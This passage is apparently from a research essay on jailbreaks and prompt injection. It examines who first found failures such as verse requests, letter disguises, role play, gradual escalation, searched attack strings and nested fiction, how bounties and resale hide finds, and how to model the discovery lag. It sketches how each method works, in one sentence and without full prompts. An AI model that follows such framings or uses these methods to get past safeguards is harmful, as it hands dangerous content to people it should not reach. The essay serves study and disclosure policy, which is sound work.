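They did know of an April 2023 paper by Li and colleagues on "multi-step" attacks that got personal information out of ChatGPT. If any attack in several steps counts as the same failure, this paper shortens the gap to between 60 and 150 days. But the steps in such an attack don't always ask for a bit more each time, and the 2024 paper better matches the narrower description, in which they do.

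### Strings found by computer search

On 27 July 2023, Zou and colleagues published a method that no hobbyist is known to have found earlier. They used a computer to search for a gibberish-looking string of characters that makes a model answer a forbidden request when added to the end of it. The New York Times (2023) reported the next day that the researchers had developed the strings on open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and were surprised that the method also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

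A person cannot find such a string by hand, because there are too many possible strings and most of them do nothing. With access to a model's internal numbers, a program can estimate which changes to a string would make an answer more likely than a refusal, try the most promising ones, and repeat the process many times. Ordinary chatbot users see only the replies, so they have nothing comparable to guide a search.

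Wei and colleagues cite two academic precedents for the method. A 2019 paper by Wallace and colleagues described "universal adversarial triggers", short strings that make many different inputs go wrong, and a March 2023 paper by Jones and colleagues covered automated searches for inputs that produce unwanted text. The models Wallace and colleagues targeted had no safety training to defeat, so their failures were not jailbreaks by definition. But the idea of searching for a string was at least four years old, and researchers had developed it throughout that time. Earlier in July 2023, Wei and colleagues had called the automated discovery of jailbreaks an open question, which was soon answered.

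Storey's line of disguised letters, which came five months earlier, does not count as a hobbyist's version of the same thing, though it may look similar. A person can read the words under the disguise, and no search produced them.

Bruce Schneier wrote in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) that OpenAI could block any particular string but that there were "infinitely more where that came from". He called these strings prompt injections, though by the usual distinction they are jailbreaks. The case has a clear first record but, because it was so widely publicized, no measurable discovery lag.

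Researchers were also first to have one language model attack another, in a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues that came out before ChatGPT (he is not the Perez who wrote about prompt injection). ChatGPT users then had the idea too, according to the release-day round-up, which reports that ChatGPT could jailbreak itself if asked nicely. The two cases are only loosely similar, because Perez's model wrote large numbers of test questions for another model, while the ChatGPT users wanted a trick they could use at once.

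### The dated cases together

The table includes only cases with a checkable record on at least one side. Where a source gives only a month or a year, the gap is a range that allows for every possible day.

| Failure | Earlier record | Later record | Evidence for the informal record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the answer in an unusual style | *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, 5 December 2022 | Wei and colleagues, July 2023 | Dated round-up with tests; second copy | 208 to 238 days |
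| Verse, in the request or the answer, gets past a refusal | The same post | Bisconti and colleagues, 19 November 2025 | The same | 1,080 days |
| The user disguises the letters of the request | Storey, 24 February 2023 | Wei and colleagues, July 2023 | Archived thread that gives its own date | 127 to 157 days |
| The user asks for a little more at each turn | Interviews by Inie and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2023 | The "foot-in-the-door" paper, 2024 | Researchers' recording | 335 to 761 days |
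| The user splits up sensitive words | Undecided: Nin_kat or Kang and colleagues | Undecided | Estimate from the post's serial number | A few weeks at most, in either direction |
| The user makes the model play a part without rules | Ganguli and colleagues, September 2022 | LessWrong, 4 December 2022 | Dated round-up | 65 to 94 days |
| An outsider's text overrides a developer's instructions | Cefalu, 3 May 2022 | Goodside, 11 September 2022 | Contemporary blog post | 131 days |
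| A language model writes the attack | Ethan Perez and colleagues, 2022 | *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, December 2022 | Round-up | Less than a year |
| A computer searches for a string that defeats refusals | Zou and colleagues, 27 July 2023 | No independent find known | None | Cannot be measured |

The informal record is earlier in the top four rows, while in the bottom four the earlier record comes from researchers or, for prompt injection, a startup. This even split means little, because the poetry case takes up two rows and so adds an extra one to the informal count. Not everyone on the informal side was a hobbyist, either. Inie's interviewees included professionals, and Storey's occupation is unclear from his thread.

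Few of the gaps are discovery lags. Wei and colleagues, who wrote the later record in two rows, had plainly heard of many informal finds, since they cite them. The gaps in the role-play and prompt-injection rows are closer to discovery lags, because the later finders may well have worked independently.

### Cases with half a date

Official records can mislead about when a failure was first found. On 25 April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software weaknesses, released a formal notice titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. One of the two, "Inception", asks a model to imagine a fictional scene and then a further scene in which it has no safeguards. ChatGPT's first users had already hidden forbidden requests inside fiction, and Liu and colleagues had measured this kind of pretending by May 2023. The 872 days between the post of 5 December 2022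 and the notice would therefore be a misleading measure of discovery lag. The scene within a scene may have been new in 2025, or the number of services it worked on.

An earlier notice, the CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), is dated 30 January 2025 and concerns questions set in a particular historical period. No matching paper or older post has been found, so there is no other date to compare it with.

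The best-known case of 2026 is even less well documented. When the US government acted over a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. According to its statement, which Willison reproduces, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The statement doesn't identify the finder or give a date of discovery. If the description is right, many programmers may have made much the same request without thinking of it as an attack, in which case a "first find" would mean very little.

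### Which failures fall to hobbyists

Hobbyists do best with failures that one person can find by typing. Inie and colleagues contrast language models with the image-recognition programs that researchers had been fooling for years. Those attacks took technical skill, because the attacker had to calculate tiny changes to a picture. With a chatbot, the attacker uses only ordinary language and can tell from the reply at once whether an idea worked. A bored person might try asking for a poem, asking again and asking for slightly more, all in one evening.

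A study by Yu and colleagues, which Inie and colleagues summarise, supports this. In it, 92 people from different backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models. People with no special training succeeded, though those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to do better. So millions of people could find a clever trick that needs only plain words. Researchers could find it too, but there are far fewer of them.

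Researchers have the advantage when an attack needs a model's weights, a lot of computing, or both. Examples include searching for attack strings and switching off the internal activity that goes with a refusal, which requires tools for studying what happens inside a model. The advantage is smaller for open models, because hobbyists can download them too. They can retrain an open model on examples with the refusals removed, which takes far less expertise than working out how refusals arise. Access and equipment matter more than a research post, and both get cheaper over time.

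Researchers are more consistently the first to measure a failure than the first to discover it. A hobbyist who had found that verse helps was unlikely to collect 60,000 answers to find out how much, since he only needed to know whether it worked for him.

When Wei and colleagues asked models to rewrite a request in a form that the models could later decode, Claude produced the same encoding that the team had been testing by hand, and GPT-4 produced Spanish with numbers in place of letters. Such codes were surely in both models' training data, so the models hardly invented them. But a person who had never heard of the encoding could have got it from Claude and posted it the same day.

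A failure also cannot be found before a model has it. The developer's staff and testers get early access to a more capable model, but everyone else can start looking for its new weaknesses at the same time, when it is released. For these failures, it makes sense to count the days from the model's release as well as the days between finds.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Counting the rows in a table like this one cannot show how often hobbyists discover failures first, because the table includes only cases that somebody remembered.

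Suppose hobbyists were the first to find 50 out of 100 failures. People like stories in which amateurs beat experts, so suppose also that a hobbyist-first case has a 30% chance of being remembered and a researcher-first case only 10%. A table would then contain about 15 hobbyist-first cases and five researcher-first cases, and hobbyists would seem to have been first 75% of the time. The bias could also run the other way, since papers are much easier to find than deleted posts. Without knowing both chances, nobody can calculate the true share from the table.

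People are also more likely to retell a three-year gap between a find and its paper than a nine-day one, so an average of remembered gaps will probably be too long. But some of the longest gaps are missing because they have not ended. A version of this table made in October 2025 would have left out the 1,080-day gap, because the paper on verse did not exist yet. Other tricks from December 2022 may still not have been described in a paper.

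For a fairer count, an investigator would fix the list of failures before looking up any dates. The list could start with the 30 methods that Wei and colleagues tested, or the techniques in Inie and colleagues' catalogue. The investigator would search equally hard for the earliest informal and formal records of each failure, and would keep cases where the dates tie, a record is missing or the result is uninteresting. The list would still be biased, because Wei and colleagues chose methods that fitted their theory, and Inie and colleagues mostly talked to people who post in public. But readers could see and debate that bias, which they can't do when the list comes from memory.

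## Who gets credit, and how paid reporting changed what is public

The people behind the two most famous finds mostly did get credit, though stories about hobbyists who found a jailbreak first often say that nobody credited them. The Washington Post interviewed Walker, the student who probably wrote DAN, and several security writers credited Jon Cefalu with finding prompt injection before it became famous. But Walker talked to reporters and Cefalu published his emails. People who do neither are easier to overlook, and even Walker is missing from Know Your Meme's history of DAN.

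Some jailbreaks are credited only to an unnamed user of a website. In April 2023 Fortune described a prompt that asked GPT-4 to act as a translator and thereby got it to explain how to make a firebomb. Alex Albert, who ran the website Jailbreak Chat, told the magazine about the prompt, and the article attributed it to "a Jailbreak Chat user".

### What five papers name

Papers differ in how specifically they identify the people behind a jailbreak. The table covers five papers that studied methods hobbyists were already using, or similar ones.

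| Paper | What it points to for informal finds |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Individual posts, including ones by Zack Witten, Boaz Barak and the Reddit user Nin_kat |
| Liu and colleagues | The website Jailbreak Chat |
| Shen and colleagues | Websites, a subreddit, a Discord server and a LessWrong round-up |
| Gasmi and colleagues | Online communities in general, with Shen's paper as the reference for DAN |
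| Bisconti and colleagues | None of the December 2022 posts about poems |

One of the five papers cites individuals, three mainly cite the places where the finds were posted, and one cites none of the early posts. For most of these finds, "unnamed" would therefore be more accurate than "uncredited". "Uncredited" fits only the last paper's case, and may be unfair even there, because asking for an answer in verse is a different trick from writing the request in verse.

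Five papers are too few for a percentage, and they are not a random sample. Informal sources are easier to trace when a paper cites them, so this list probably makes researchers look more generous with credit than they are. The list is based on the sources each paper used, and could miss a name in a footnote or an acknowledgement. A paper may also credit someone other than the finder, as when it cites Witten's thread, which collected known jailbreaks.

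### Why the names drop out

Jailbreakers who want to keep their accounts have good reason not to use their real names. In 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models and learns from how they use them. But the spokesperson also said it would warn or suspend users who kept entering prompts that broke its policies, and might ban them.

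Jailbreakers can get credit under a pseudonym. OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o at about 10:30 am Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 pm, according to VentureBeat, someone called Pliny the Prompter posted a working jailbreak for it on X. The find has a public date, accurate to the minute, and is credited to a name readers recognise, because Pliny had used it long enough to build a reputation. Few jailbreakers had built one, since most of the accounts in Shen's archive shared a jailbreak only once.

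Researchers also remove names for ethical reasons. Shen and colleagues promised not to try to identify users, to report results only in aggregate, and to share their dataset in anonymised form. These are sensible rules for studying people who never agreed to take part. Naming accounts could also have got their owners into trouble, because the team raised its concerns with the security team at FlowGPT, one of the websites it studied, and an investigation began. But the same rules take credit away from someone who posted a clever prompt under a username hoping people would notice, and later researchers can't easily restore that credit from the anonymised data.

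Researchers could ask users whether they want credit, but contacting them might complicate the ethics review. For Shen's study, it would have meant writing to hundreds of users. The review boards at Shen's institutions did not regard the study as research on human subjects, because it used only public data and involved no contact with the people who had written the prompts.

Names also go missing on websites. Shen and colleagues counted the accounts that posted prompts on FlowGPT and on another site, AIPRM, but give no count for Jailbreak Chat, possibly because that site did not show who submitted each prompt. A reader who follows a citation to Jailbreak Chat's front page would now have to look for an archived copy, which might not name the submitter either.

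Academic writers also prefer to cite papers. For the history of DAN, Gasmi and colleagues cite a survey of jailbreaks by Shen and colleagues, which describes hundreds of accounts without identifying their owners. A reader who followed that citation would probably not find Walker's post.

Researchers' tools also use hobbyists' prompts. Shen and colleagues point out that automatic methods for generating jailbreaks often start from prompts that people had already posted online. A paper about such a method may cite the dataset that supplied the prompts rather than the people who wrote them, and the dataset may not name them either.

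### What the measurers can claim

Researchers can reply that they never claimed to have invented these jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues call their work the first systematic study of jailbreaks "in the wild", which claims priority only for the study. Defining and measuring a failure is also a contribution, as their paper shows.

The team asked six models questions about 13 kinds of forbidden subject. One open model, Dolly, gave forbidden answers about 86% of the time without any jailbreak. Someone who posted a jailbreak for Dolly could have been praised for getting answers that a plain request would usually have produced. Noticing this requires a comparison with plain requests, which few hobbyists made.

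The team also learned more about why old prompts had stopped working. The most effective prompts succeeded 48% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When the team changed a tenth of the words in them, the success rate rose to 86%. This suggests that OpenAI's new safeguard mostly recognised familiar wording and had not fixed the underlying weakness. That would be hard to learn from a thread where people disagree about whether a prompt still works.

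They also tested three separate filters that developers can add to a model. The best one reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks by only nine percentage points. A company could use that number when choosing a filter, while it could have learned from a list of prompts only that it had a problem.

Papers should still credit the person who wrote the prompt. A paper can cite the earliest known record of a trick in one sentence and describe its own measurement in the next. The four grades of find help assign credit, because different people may have reached each grade first, as they did with role play.

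In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. He thought many of these repeats stay hidden because scientists often abandon their work when they learn that someone has beaten them to it. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed what he called Stigler's law, which he credited to Merton. It holds that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer.

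Prompt injection roughly follows the pattern, since people came to associate it with Willison, who was not the first to use the name or to find the failure. If Merton was right, even Cefalu may only be the earliest finder who left a record, so "earliest known" is a safer label than "discoverer".

### From open posts to prizes

The jailbreakers of December 2022 mostly wanted fun and status, which gave them reasons to post what they found. Since then, developers and contest organisers have offered money, and how much the public learns depends on the terms they set. A contest can leave an excellent record. Schulhoff's 2023 competition, HackAPrompt, for example, published its contestants' prompts as a dataset.

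Anthropic disclosed less, but still a useful amount, about its test of Constitutional Classifiers, programs trained to detect and block attempts to get dangerous information from a model. According to The Decoder, 183 people attacked a prototype over two months and nobody got past all of its safeguards.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The contest had eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak. HackerOne, which ran the contest with Anthropic, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

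Four teams won. One used a universal jailbreak, one used an almost universal jailbreak, and two used several jailbreaks. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, well above the $30,000 for the two advertised prizes. A smaller group had failed, but it attacked a different version of the system, so the larger group's success may not be due to its size.

OpenAI's bounties for biology jailbreaks are more secretive. In July 2025, OpenAI opened applications for one that offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions. It offered another $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. Participants had to be invited or have their applications accepted. A non-disclosure agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (a completion is the model's answer). OpenAI used the same prizes and wording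 for GPT-5 that August.

In April 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* cut the questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize and the confidentiality terms. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

| Programme | Prize money | Who took part | What the organiser disclosed or kept confidential |
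|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, two-month test of a prototype | $15,000 | 183 people | Disclosed that nobody got past all the safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | $55,000 paid | 339 people | Disclosed the number of winning teams and four broad kinds of method |
| OpenAI, from July 2025 | $25,000 and $10,000 | People it invited or accepted | Prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential |
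| OpenAI, GPT-5, from August 2025 | $25,000 and $10,000 | People it invited or accepted | The same |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | $25,000, then $50,000 from July | People it invited or accepted | The same |
| OpenAI, permanent programme from July 2026 | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |

Most jailbreaks do not qualify for this money. OpenAI also runs a public Safety Bug Bounty, described in Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes control of an agent (a program that uses a language model to act on someone's behalf), provided that the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI refers people who find them to its occasional private campaigns on particular harms. Many writers ignore the distinction between jailbreaks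 and prompt injection, but it can now determine whether a finder gets paid.

Later in the year, Hale (2026) reported in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* that OpenAI was raising its bug bounty rewards for security researchers. The larger rewards will change what jailbreakers do only if the programme accepts jailbreaks.

The public bounty also excludes problems that are widely known or easy to find. Somebody else will probably find an easy flaw soon, so in effect OpenAI doesn't pay for flaws with short discovery lags. This makes sense, since keeping such a flaw quiet gains little time. Someone who gets ChatGPT to swear by inventing a new character has no bounty to claim and may as well post the prompt, while someone who finds a universal jailbreak for biology could earn $50,000 by keeping it confidential. The public record therefore includes many trivial finds but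 is missing some of the most serious ones.

### What confidentiality costs

A private report lets the developer start on a fix before the jailbreak is public. OpenAI had no such warning when Pliny posted the GPT-4o jailbreak, and anyone could paste the prompt into ChatGPT until the company blocked it. Payment may also attract people who would otherwise have reported nothing or sold the jailbreak.

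OpenAI's agreements with testers make it harder to work out later who found a jailbreak first. If a tester finds a new class of jailbreak under one of these agreements in September 2025, and a university team publishes the same class in March 2026, the university team will appear in the public record as the discoverers. The tester can't correct the record without OpenAI's permission, because the agreement covers both the finding and the emails about it. Cefalu, by contrast, was free to publish his emails.

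Even a bounty programme can record a find later than it happened. Applications for OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty opened on 25 August 2025, and testing began on 16 September. Someone who found a universal jailbreak the day applications opened had a financial reason to keep it secret for 22 days, and OpenAI's records might then date the find three weeks late.

When a prize goes only to the first person to succeed, a tester who hears that somebody has already won has less reason to finish, much like Merton's scientists who abandoned their work. The contest may then stop producing rediscoveries just when they would have been most informative. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by paying four teams.

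How much history the secrecy hides depends on whether we count individual prompts or classes of method. HackerOne lists four classes that worked well in Anthropic's contest: encoded prompts, role play, harmless substitutes for harmful words, and prompt injection. At least two of these, encoding and role play, were used on ChatGPT in December 2022, more than two years earlier. The winners probably wrote new prompts, but there is no sign in the list that they found a new class. If OpenAI's testers also work mainly with old classes, the agreements hide many prompts but few new classes. Nobody outside the company can check this, because even a list as general as HackerOne's would count as a finding under the agreements.

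OpenAI could publish such a list without revealing any prompts, giving the date of each successful report and the number of testers who found the same thing independently. Its records should be much better than anything on Reddit, because testers submit complete prompts to a single platform and know which model they are attacking.

Jailbreakers who report privately can still receive public recognition. LiFO's *Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα*, a Greek summary of a Guardian feature, profiles Valen Tagliabue, who studied psychology and cognitive science and jailbreaks models through flattery, threats and other emotional pressure. He tells the developer when an attack succeeds. He has worked with AI laboratories and done well in contests, and he says money is not his main motive.

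Readers know Tagliabue's name and general approach, but they can't date his individual finds. The prompts for many of the first ChatGPT jailbreaks survive, but nobody knows who wrote them.

The application process also favours people like him. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. A hobbyist who is known only by a username and wants to stay anonymous may not apply. Such people will still look for jailbreaks, but their finds will reach OpenAI by some other route or not at all.

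### Jailbreaks for sale

Some people sell jailbreaks instead of reporting them. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarises work by Open Measures, a company that monitors fringe websites. Open Measures researcher Ryan Aliapoulios says people come across jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, a messaging service. He thinks X serves mainly as advertising that leads people to the other platforms, though he calls this a subjective reading.

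In its June 2026 *Flash Report*, the security company ZeroFox cites a criminal forum user who said that Telegram channels and bots were selling jailbreak prompts cheaply. A seller on Telegram claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model but named no prices. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

One day after Fable 5's release on 9 June, someone on another forum claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on security topics. They shared the jailbreak for free, with a demonstration and an explanation. ZeroFox reports the claim but doesn't confirm that the method worked, and offers no evidence that this jailbreak led to the US government's order that week.

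In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens covers the year to July 2026 for Bitsight, another security company. Its researchers found jailbreak activity in forums, code repositories, Telegram channels and direct messages, and some of the conversations resembled a marketplace. Users had also begun to automate jailbreaking, for instance by retrying failed prompts or testing prompts on several models. But many of the older prompts had never worked, and one forum post had been advertising the same free ChatGPT jailbreak since 2023.

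Both companies sell protection against such threats, so they have a reason to overstate how active the market is. An offer for sale is also poor evidence of a new find. A seller can copy a prompt from Reddit, and a buyer can't easily test a prompt before paying, because anyone who has read it no longer needs to buy it. Ten offers might come from ten independent finds, from one find that nine people copied, or from no working jailbreak at all.

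Reliable prices would be more informative than the number of offers. So far the only evidence that working jailbreaks are cheap is a remark by one anonymous forum user. If they are cheap, they are probably easy to find, and anyone who keeps one secret should expect others to find it soon. The $50,000 bounty suggests that a universal jailbreak for biology is much harder to find, although OpenAI may also be paying that much because of the harm such a jailbreak could do.

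A jailbreak sold in a private channel can leave as little public trace as one reported for a bounty. But a developer learns of the weakness from a bounty report, whereas a seller wants to keep it from the developer, since a fix would make the prompt worthless. Buyers can still pass the prompt on. If a copy turns up on a public forum months later, its date there will show when the prompt leaked, and the sale itself may never appear in any archive.

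## How counting only publications distorts the lag

Some people sell a jailbreak, report it under a confidentiality agreement or never mention it. They publish no paper, so an estimate of discovery lag that counts only papers is usually too long. Some other errors make the estimate too short. A simple model gives the size of the main error, and the others are easier to understand as departures from that model.

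### The simplest model

Suppose people independently find a certain failure at an average rate of *r* times a month, and a find is equally likely on any day, however recent the last one was. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The true discovery lag is the average time between finds, 1/*r* months.

Suppose each finder publishes with probability *p*, whatever the others do. Published finds then arrive at a rate of *pr* a month. They still arrive at random and at a steady average rate, because randomly removing finds from a Poisson process, known as thinning, leaves a slower Poisson process. The average time between published finds, which is the publication-only lag, is therefore 1/(*pr*), or 1/*p* times the true lag.

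The first publication also comes later than the first find. On average, it takes 1/*p* finders to reach one who publishes, so 1/*p* − 1, or (1 − *p*)/*p*, come before that one without publishing. The average wait between finds is 1/*r*, so the first published find comes an average of (1 − *p*)/(*pr*) after the first find.

As an invented example, let *r* be two finds a month and *p* be 0.1. Somebody finds the failure every half a month on average, but published finds average five months apart, so the lag estimated from publications is ten times too long. On average, nine people find the failure and don't publish it before someone does, so the first publication comes 4.5 months after the first find. The first person to publish has only a 10% chance of having found it first.

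These are averages, and individual gaps vary a lot. In this example, 18% of the gaps between published finds are shorter than a month and 9% are longer than a year, so two papers would be a poor basis for estimating a lag even if there were no hidden finds.

The formulas also work for a count that includes dated posts and archived threads as well as papers. In that case, *p* is the documentation probability, the chance that a find leaves a record a later researcher can locate and date. This is higher than the chance that a find leads to a paper, so the error is smaller.

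### One measurement and two unknowns

Publication dates give an estimate of *pr* but not of *p* or *r* separately. Very different situations can produce papers five months apart:

| Finds per month (*r*) | Share published (*p*) | Average gap between published finds | Average gap between all finds | Average delay from first find to first publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 5 months | 5 months | None |
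| 0.4 | 50% | 5 months | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 2 | 10% | 5 months | 0.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 20 | 1% | 5 months | About 1.5 days | Almost 5 months |

The first row could describe a computer search for attack strings, since most people who can run one are researchers who publish. The last row could describe a trick with plain words, since hardly anyone who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun writes a paper about it. Anyone who compared the two by counting papers would conclude that they were equally hard to find, even though people were finding the plain-words trick a hundred times as often.

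Historians of science have the same difficulty. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that we usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others were working on the problem without solving it. He also rejected the assumption that a discovery becomes public knowledge as soon as it is made. For example, *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many discoveries by Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

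Most scientists want credit, though, so *p* is probably high for ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure how often one scientist anticipates another. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. A later study of protein structures found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of them. Clancy then supposes that a researcher drops an idea and the chance of someone else publishing it stays at 2% to 3% a year. The chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is then 54% to 67%.

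This method could greatly overestimate the lag for jailbreaks. Suppose researchers had a 2.5% chance each year of being beaten to publishing a particular jailbreak, which would suggest a lag of 40 years. If only one finder in a thousand published, people would be finding it about 25 times a year. A weakness can therefore be very easy to find even if researchers rarely scoop one another over it.

Hidden finds are hard to measure for ordinary software too. A study by the research institute RAND, quoted by the security company Flashpoint, found that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. RAND put the chance that two people would find the same flaw at about 5.7% a year. But Pindrop, another security company, notes that studies of rediscovery lack data on private collections of flaws, such as those held by intelligence agencies. Two agencies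 could hold the same flaw for years without any researcher counting it as a rediscovery.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The model assumes that people find a failure independently and at a steady rate, and that the investigator can wait long enough to see the next publication. None of these assumptions quite holds for jailbreaks. The table compares the resulting estimate with the true discovery lag.

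| Source of error | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished finds | Too long, by a factor of 1/*p* in the simple model | Hidden finds would divide the gaps between papers |
| Copying after a viral post | Too short if copies count as rediscoveries; too long if they do not | Copies appear within days, but readers of the post can no longer find the failure independently |
| Private first find | Too short if the private finder was far ahead of everyone else | The estimate starts from a later find |
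| Failures not yet rediscovered | Too short | The longest gaps have not ended, so they are missing from the average |
| Writing and disclosure delays | Either; too long when comparing a paper with a post | Finders take different amounts of time to publish |
| Finds bunched after a model's release | Too long for finds in the rush; too short for later ones | One average mixes busy and quiet periods |
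| Choosing famous cases | Either | People retell long gaps, but important failures attract more finders |

Copying can distort the lag in both directions. If ten people post copies within ten days of a viral post, a true lag of half a month looks like a lag of one day. Excluding the copies makes the lag look too long, and patents give some idea of the size of this effect. Clancy reports that when the US patent office began disclosing applications after 18 months rather than when it granted them, the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5% to 15%. The effect is probably larger for jailbreaks because news of them travels much faster than news of patents.

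Some finders are only partly independent. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for software flaws, argues that anyone who knows the affected component or the kind of flaw has an easier search. A hobbyist who has heard only that "fiction works on the new model" is in a similar position. Treating his find as independent makes the lag look too short.

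Leaving out failures that nobody has yet rediscovered makes the average gap between publications look too short. Suppose the earlier rates hold and an investigator looks for second publications only in the six months after each first one. About 30% of the second publications would come too late to be included, and the rest would have an average gap of 2.4 months instead of five. If the investigator looked for only one month, the average would be 0.48 months. That is almost exactly the true lag, but only because the large error from the short search happens to cancel the large error from counting only publications.

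Teams differ in how long they take to publish, so the gap between two papers can differ from the gap between the discoveries. Suppose one team finds a failure on 1 January and takes six months to publish, while another finds it on 15 January and takes two. The second team's paper comes out on 15 March and the first team's on 1 July. The true lag is two weeks, but the papers are three and a half months apart and in the wrong order.

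Finds also cluster after a model's release. Suppose 20 people find a failure in the first month, and one person finds it every two months for the next ten months. The gap between finds averages about 13 days over the 11 months, but it is about a day and a half in the first month and two months after that.

The rate also differs between failures. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested AI models on finding 95 known software flaws. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts, and on average a single attempt found 68% of what a model found in four. This supports the idea that chance plays a large part in who finds what. But 40 runs by different models still missed 11 of the flaws. If jailbreaks vary as much in difficulty, those with two published finds will mostly be the easy ones, and their average lag will understate the lag for a typical failure.

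*HoF-Bench* also shows how *r* could rise suddenly. Twelve attempts by three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four attempts by the best model found 65 for $128. Once cheap models can search for a type of failure, gaps from when people searched by hand will overestimate the next gap.

Famous cases can distort the average lag in either direction. In 1922 two sociologists, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed nearly 150 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently. Clancy points out that such a list proves only that independent discovery can happen. He concludes that it is relatively common for ideas people know will be important and much less common for others. A list of famous jailbreaks may therefore contain too many that people rediscovered quickly. People also prefer stories with long gaps, which biases the list the other way, and nobody has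 measured which effect is larger.

### When the estimate comes out too short

The errors that shorten the estimated lag can outweigh the effect of missing finds, more easily when finders usually publish. If *p* is 0.8, hidden finds make the lag look 25% too long, and a 20% reduction from the other errors would cancel that. If *p* is 0.1, the other errors would have to reduce the estimate to a tenth. For papers about plain-language jailbreaks, *p* is probably well below 0.1, so a lag estimated from publications alone will usually be too long.

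The main exception is a failure that hardly anyone is looking for at first. Suppose someone at a lab finds a failure on 1 February and tells nobody. Only the lab's staff can use the model until its release on 1 December, and none of them finds it again. After the release, 20 people a month find it and one in ten publishes, so the publication-only lag, the gap between papers, is about two weeks. The true lag is ten months, roughly 20 times as long. Prompt injection is a milder example, since Cefalu's private report came four months before the first public demonstration.

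### The effect on judging a publication

Hidden finds also change how much harm and benefit can be attributed to a paper. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give a framework for deciding whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. A central part of it is counterfactual possession, their term for what attackers and defenders would each have known without the publication. For jailbreaks, the two can easily differ.

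| | The developer did not know | The developer already knew |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker knew | The paper tells attackers about the failure and warns the developer | The paper tells attackers about the failure and gives the developer little |
| Some attackers knew | The paper adds less harm, and the warning is more urgent | The paper adds less harm but gives the developer little |

If some attackers already knew of the failure, the paper is responsible for less of the later misuse. The paper's benefit is smaller only if the developer knew too. In the bottom left cell, where attackers knew and the developer did not, the benefit is greater than it would have been without the hidden finds, because the paper gives the developer a reason to repair a weakness that attackers were already using.

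How much the harm falls depends on what the attackers knew. Someone with a prompt that worked on an older model may still need a new prompt. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only 61% of the prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one model did so on another model with the same training recipe. Someone who understood the attack class could probably write a replacement, but someone who had only bought or copied a prompt might not be able to.

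Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, gives a rule for software flaws that shows how much the lag can matter. Let *B* be the cost of attacks after a flaw becomes public, and *A* the cost of attacks by a small group that knows of it earlier. Disclosing the flaw costs *B*. Keeping silent costs nothing if nobody else finds it. If an attacker does find it, silence costs *A* + *B*, because Rescorla assumes that the flaw eventually becomes public anyway. With *q* as the chance that an attacker finds it, disclosure costs less on average if

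*q*(*A* + *B*) > *B*.

*q* has to be above 50% if *A* and *B* are equal, and above 91% if the private attacks cost only a tenth as much as the public ones.

If people find a failure at a steady rate of *r* times a month, the chance that someone rediscovers it within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Suppose a company will replace a model in three months. Someone who counted only papers would estimate a rate of 0.2 a month, put the chance of rediscovery at 45%, and keep quiet. At the true rate of two a month, the chance is 99.8%, which favours disclosure even under the stricter condition. *Taking Stock* (2017), a study of how often people rediscover software flaws, similarly urges policymakers to evaluate the drawbacks of keeping flaws secret more rigorously.

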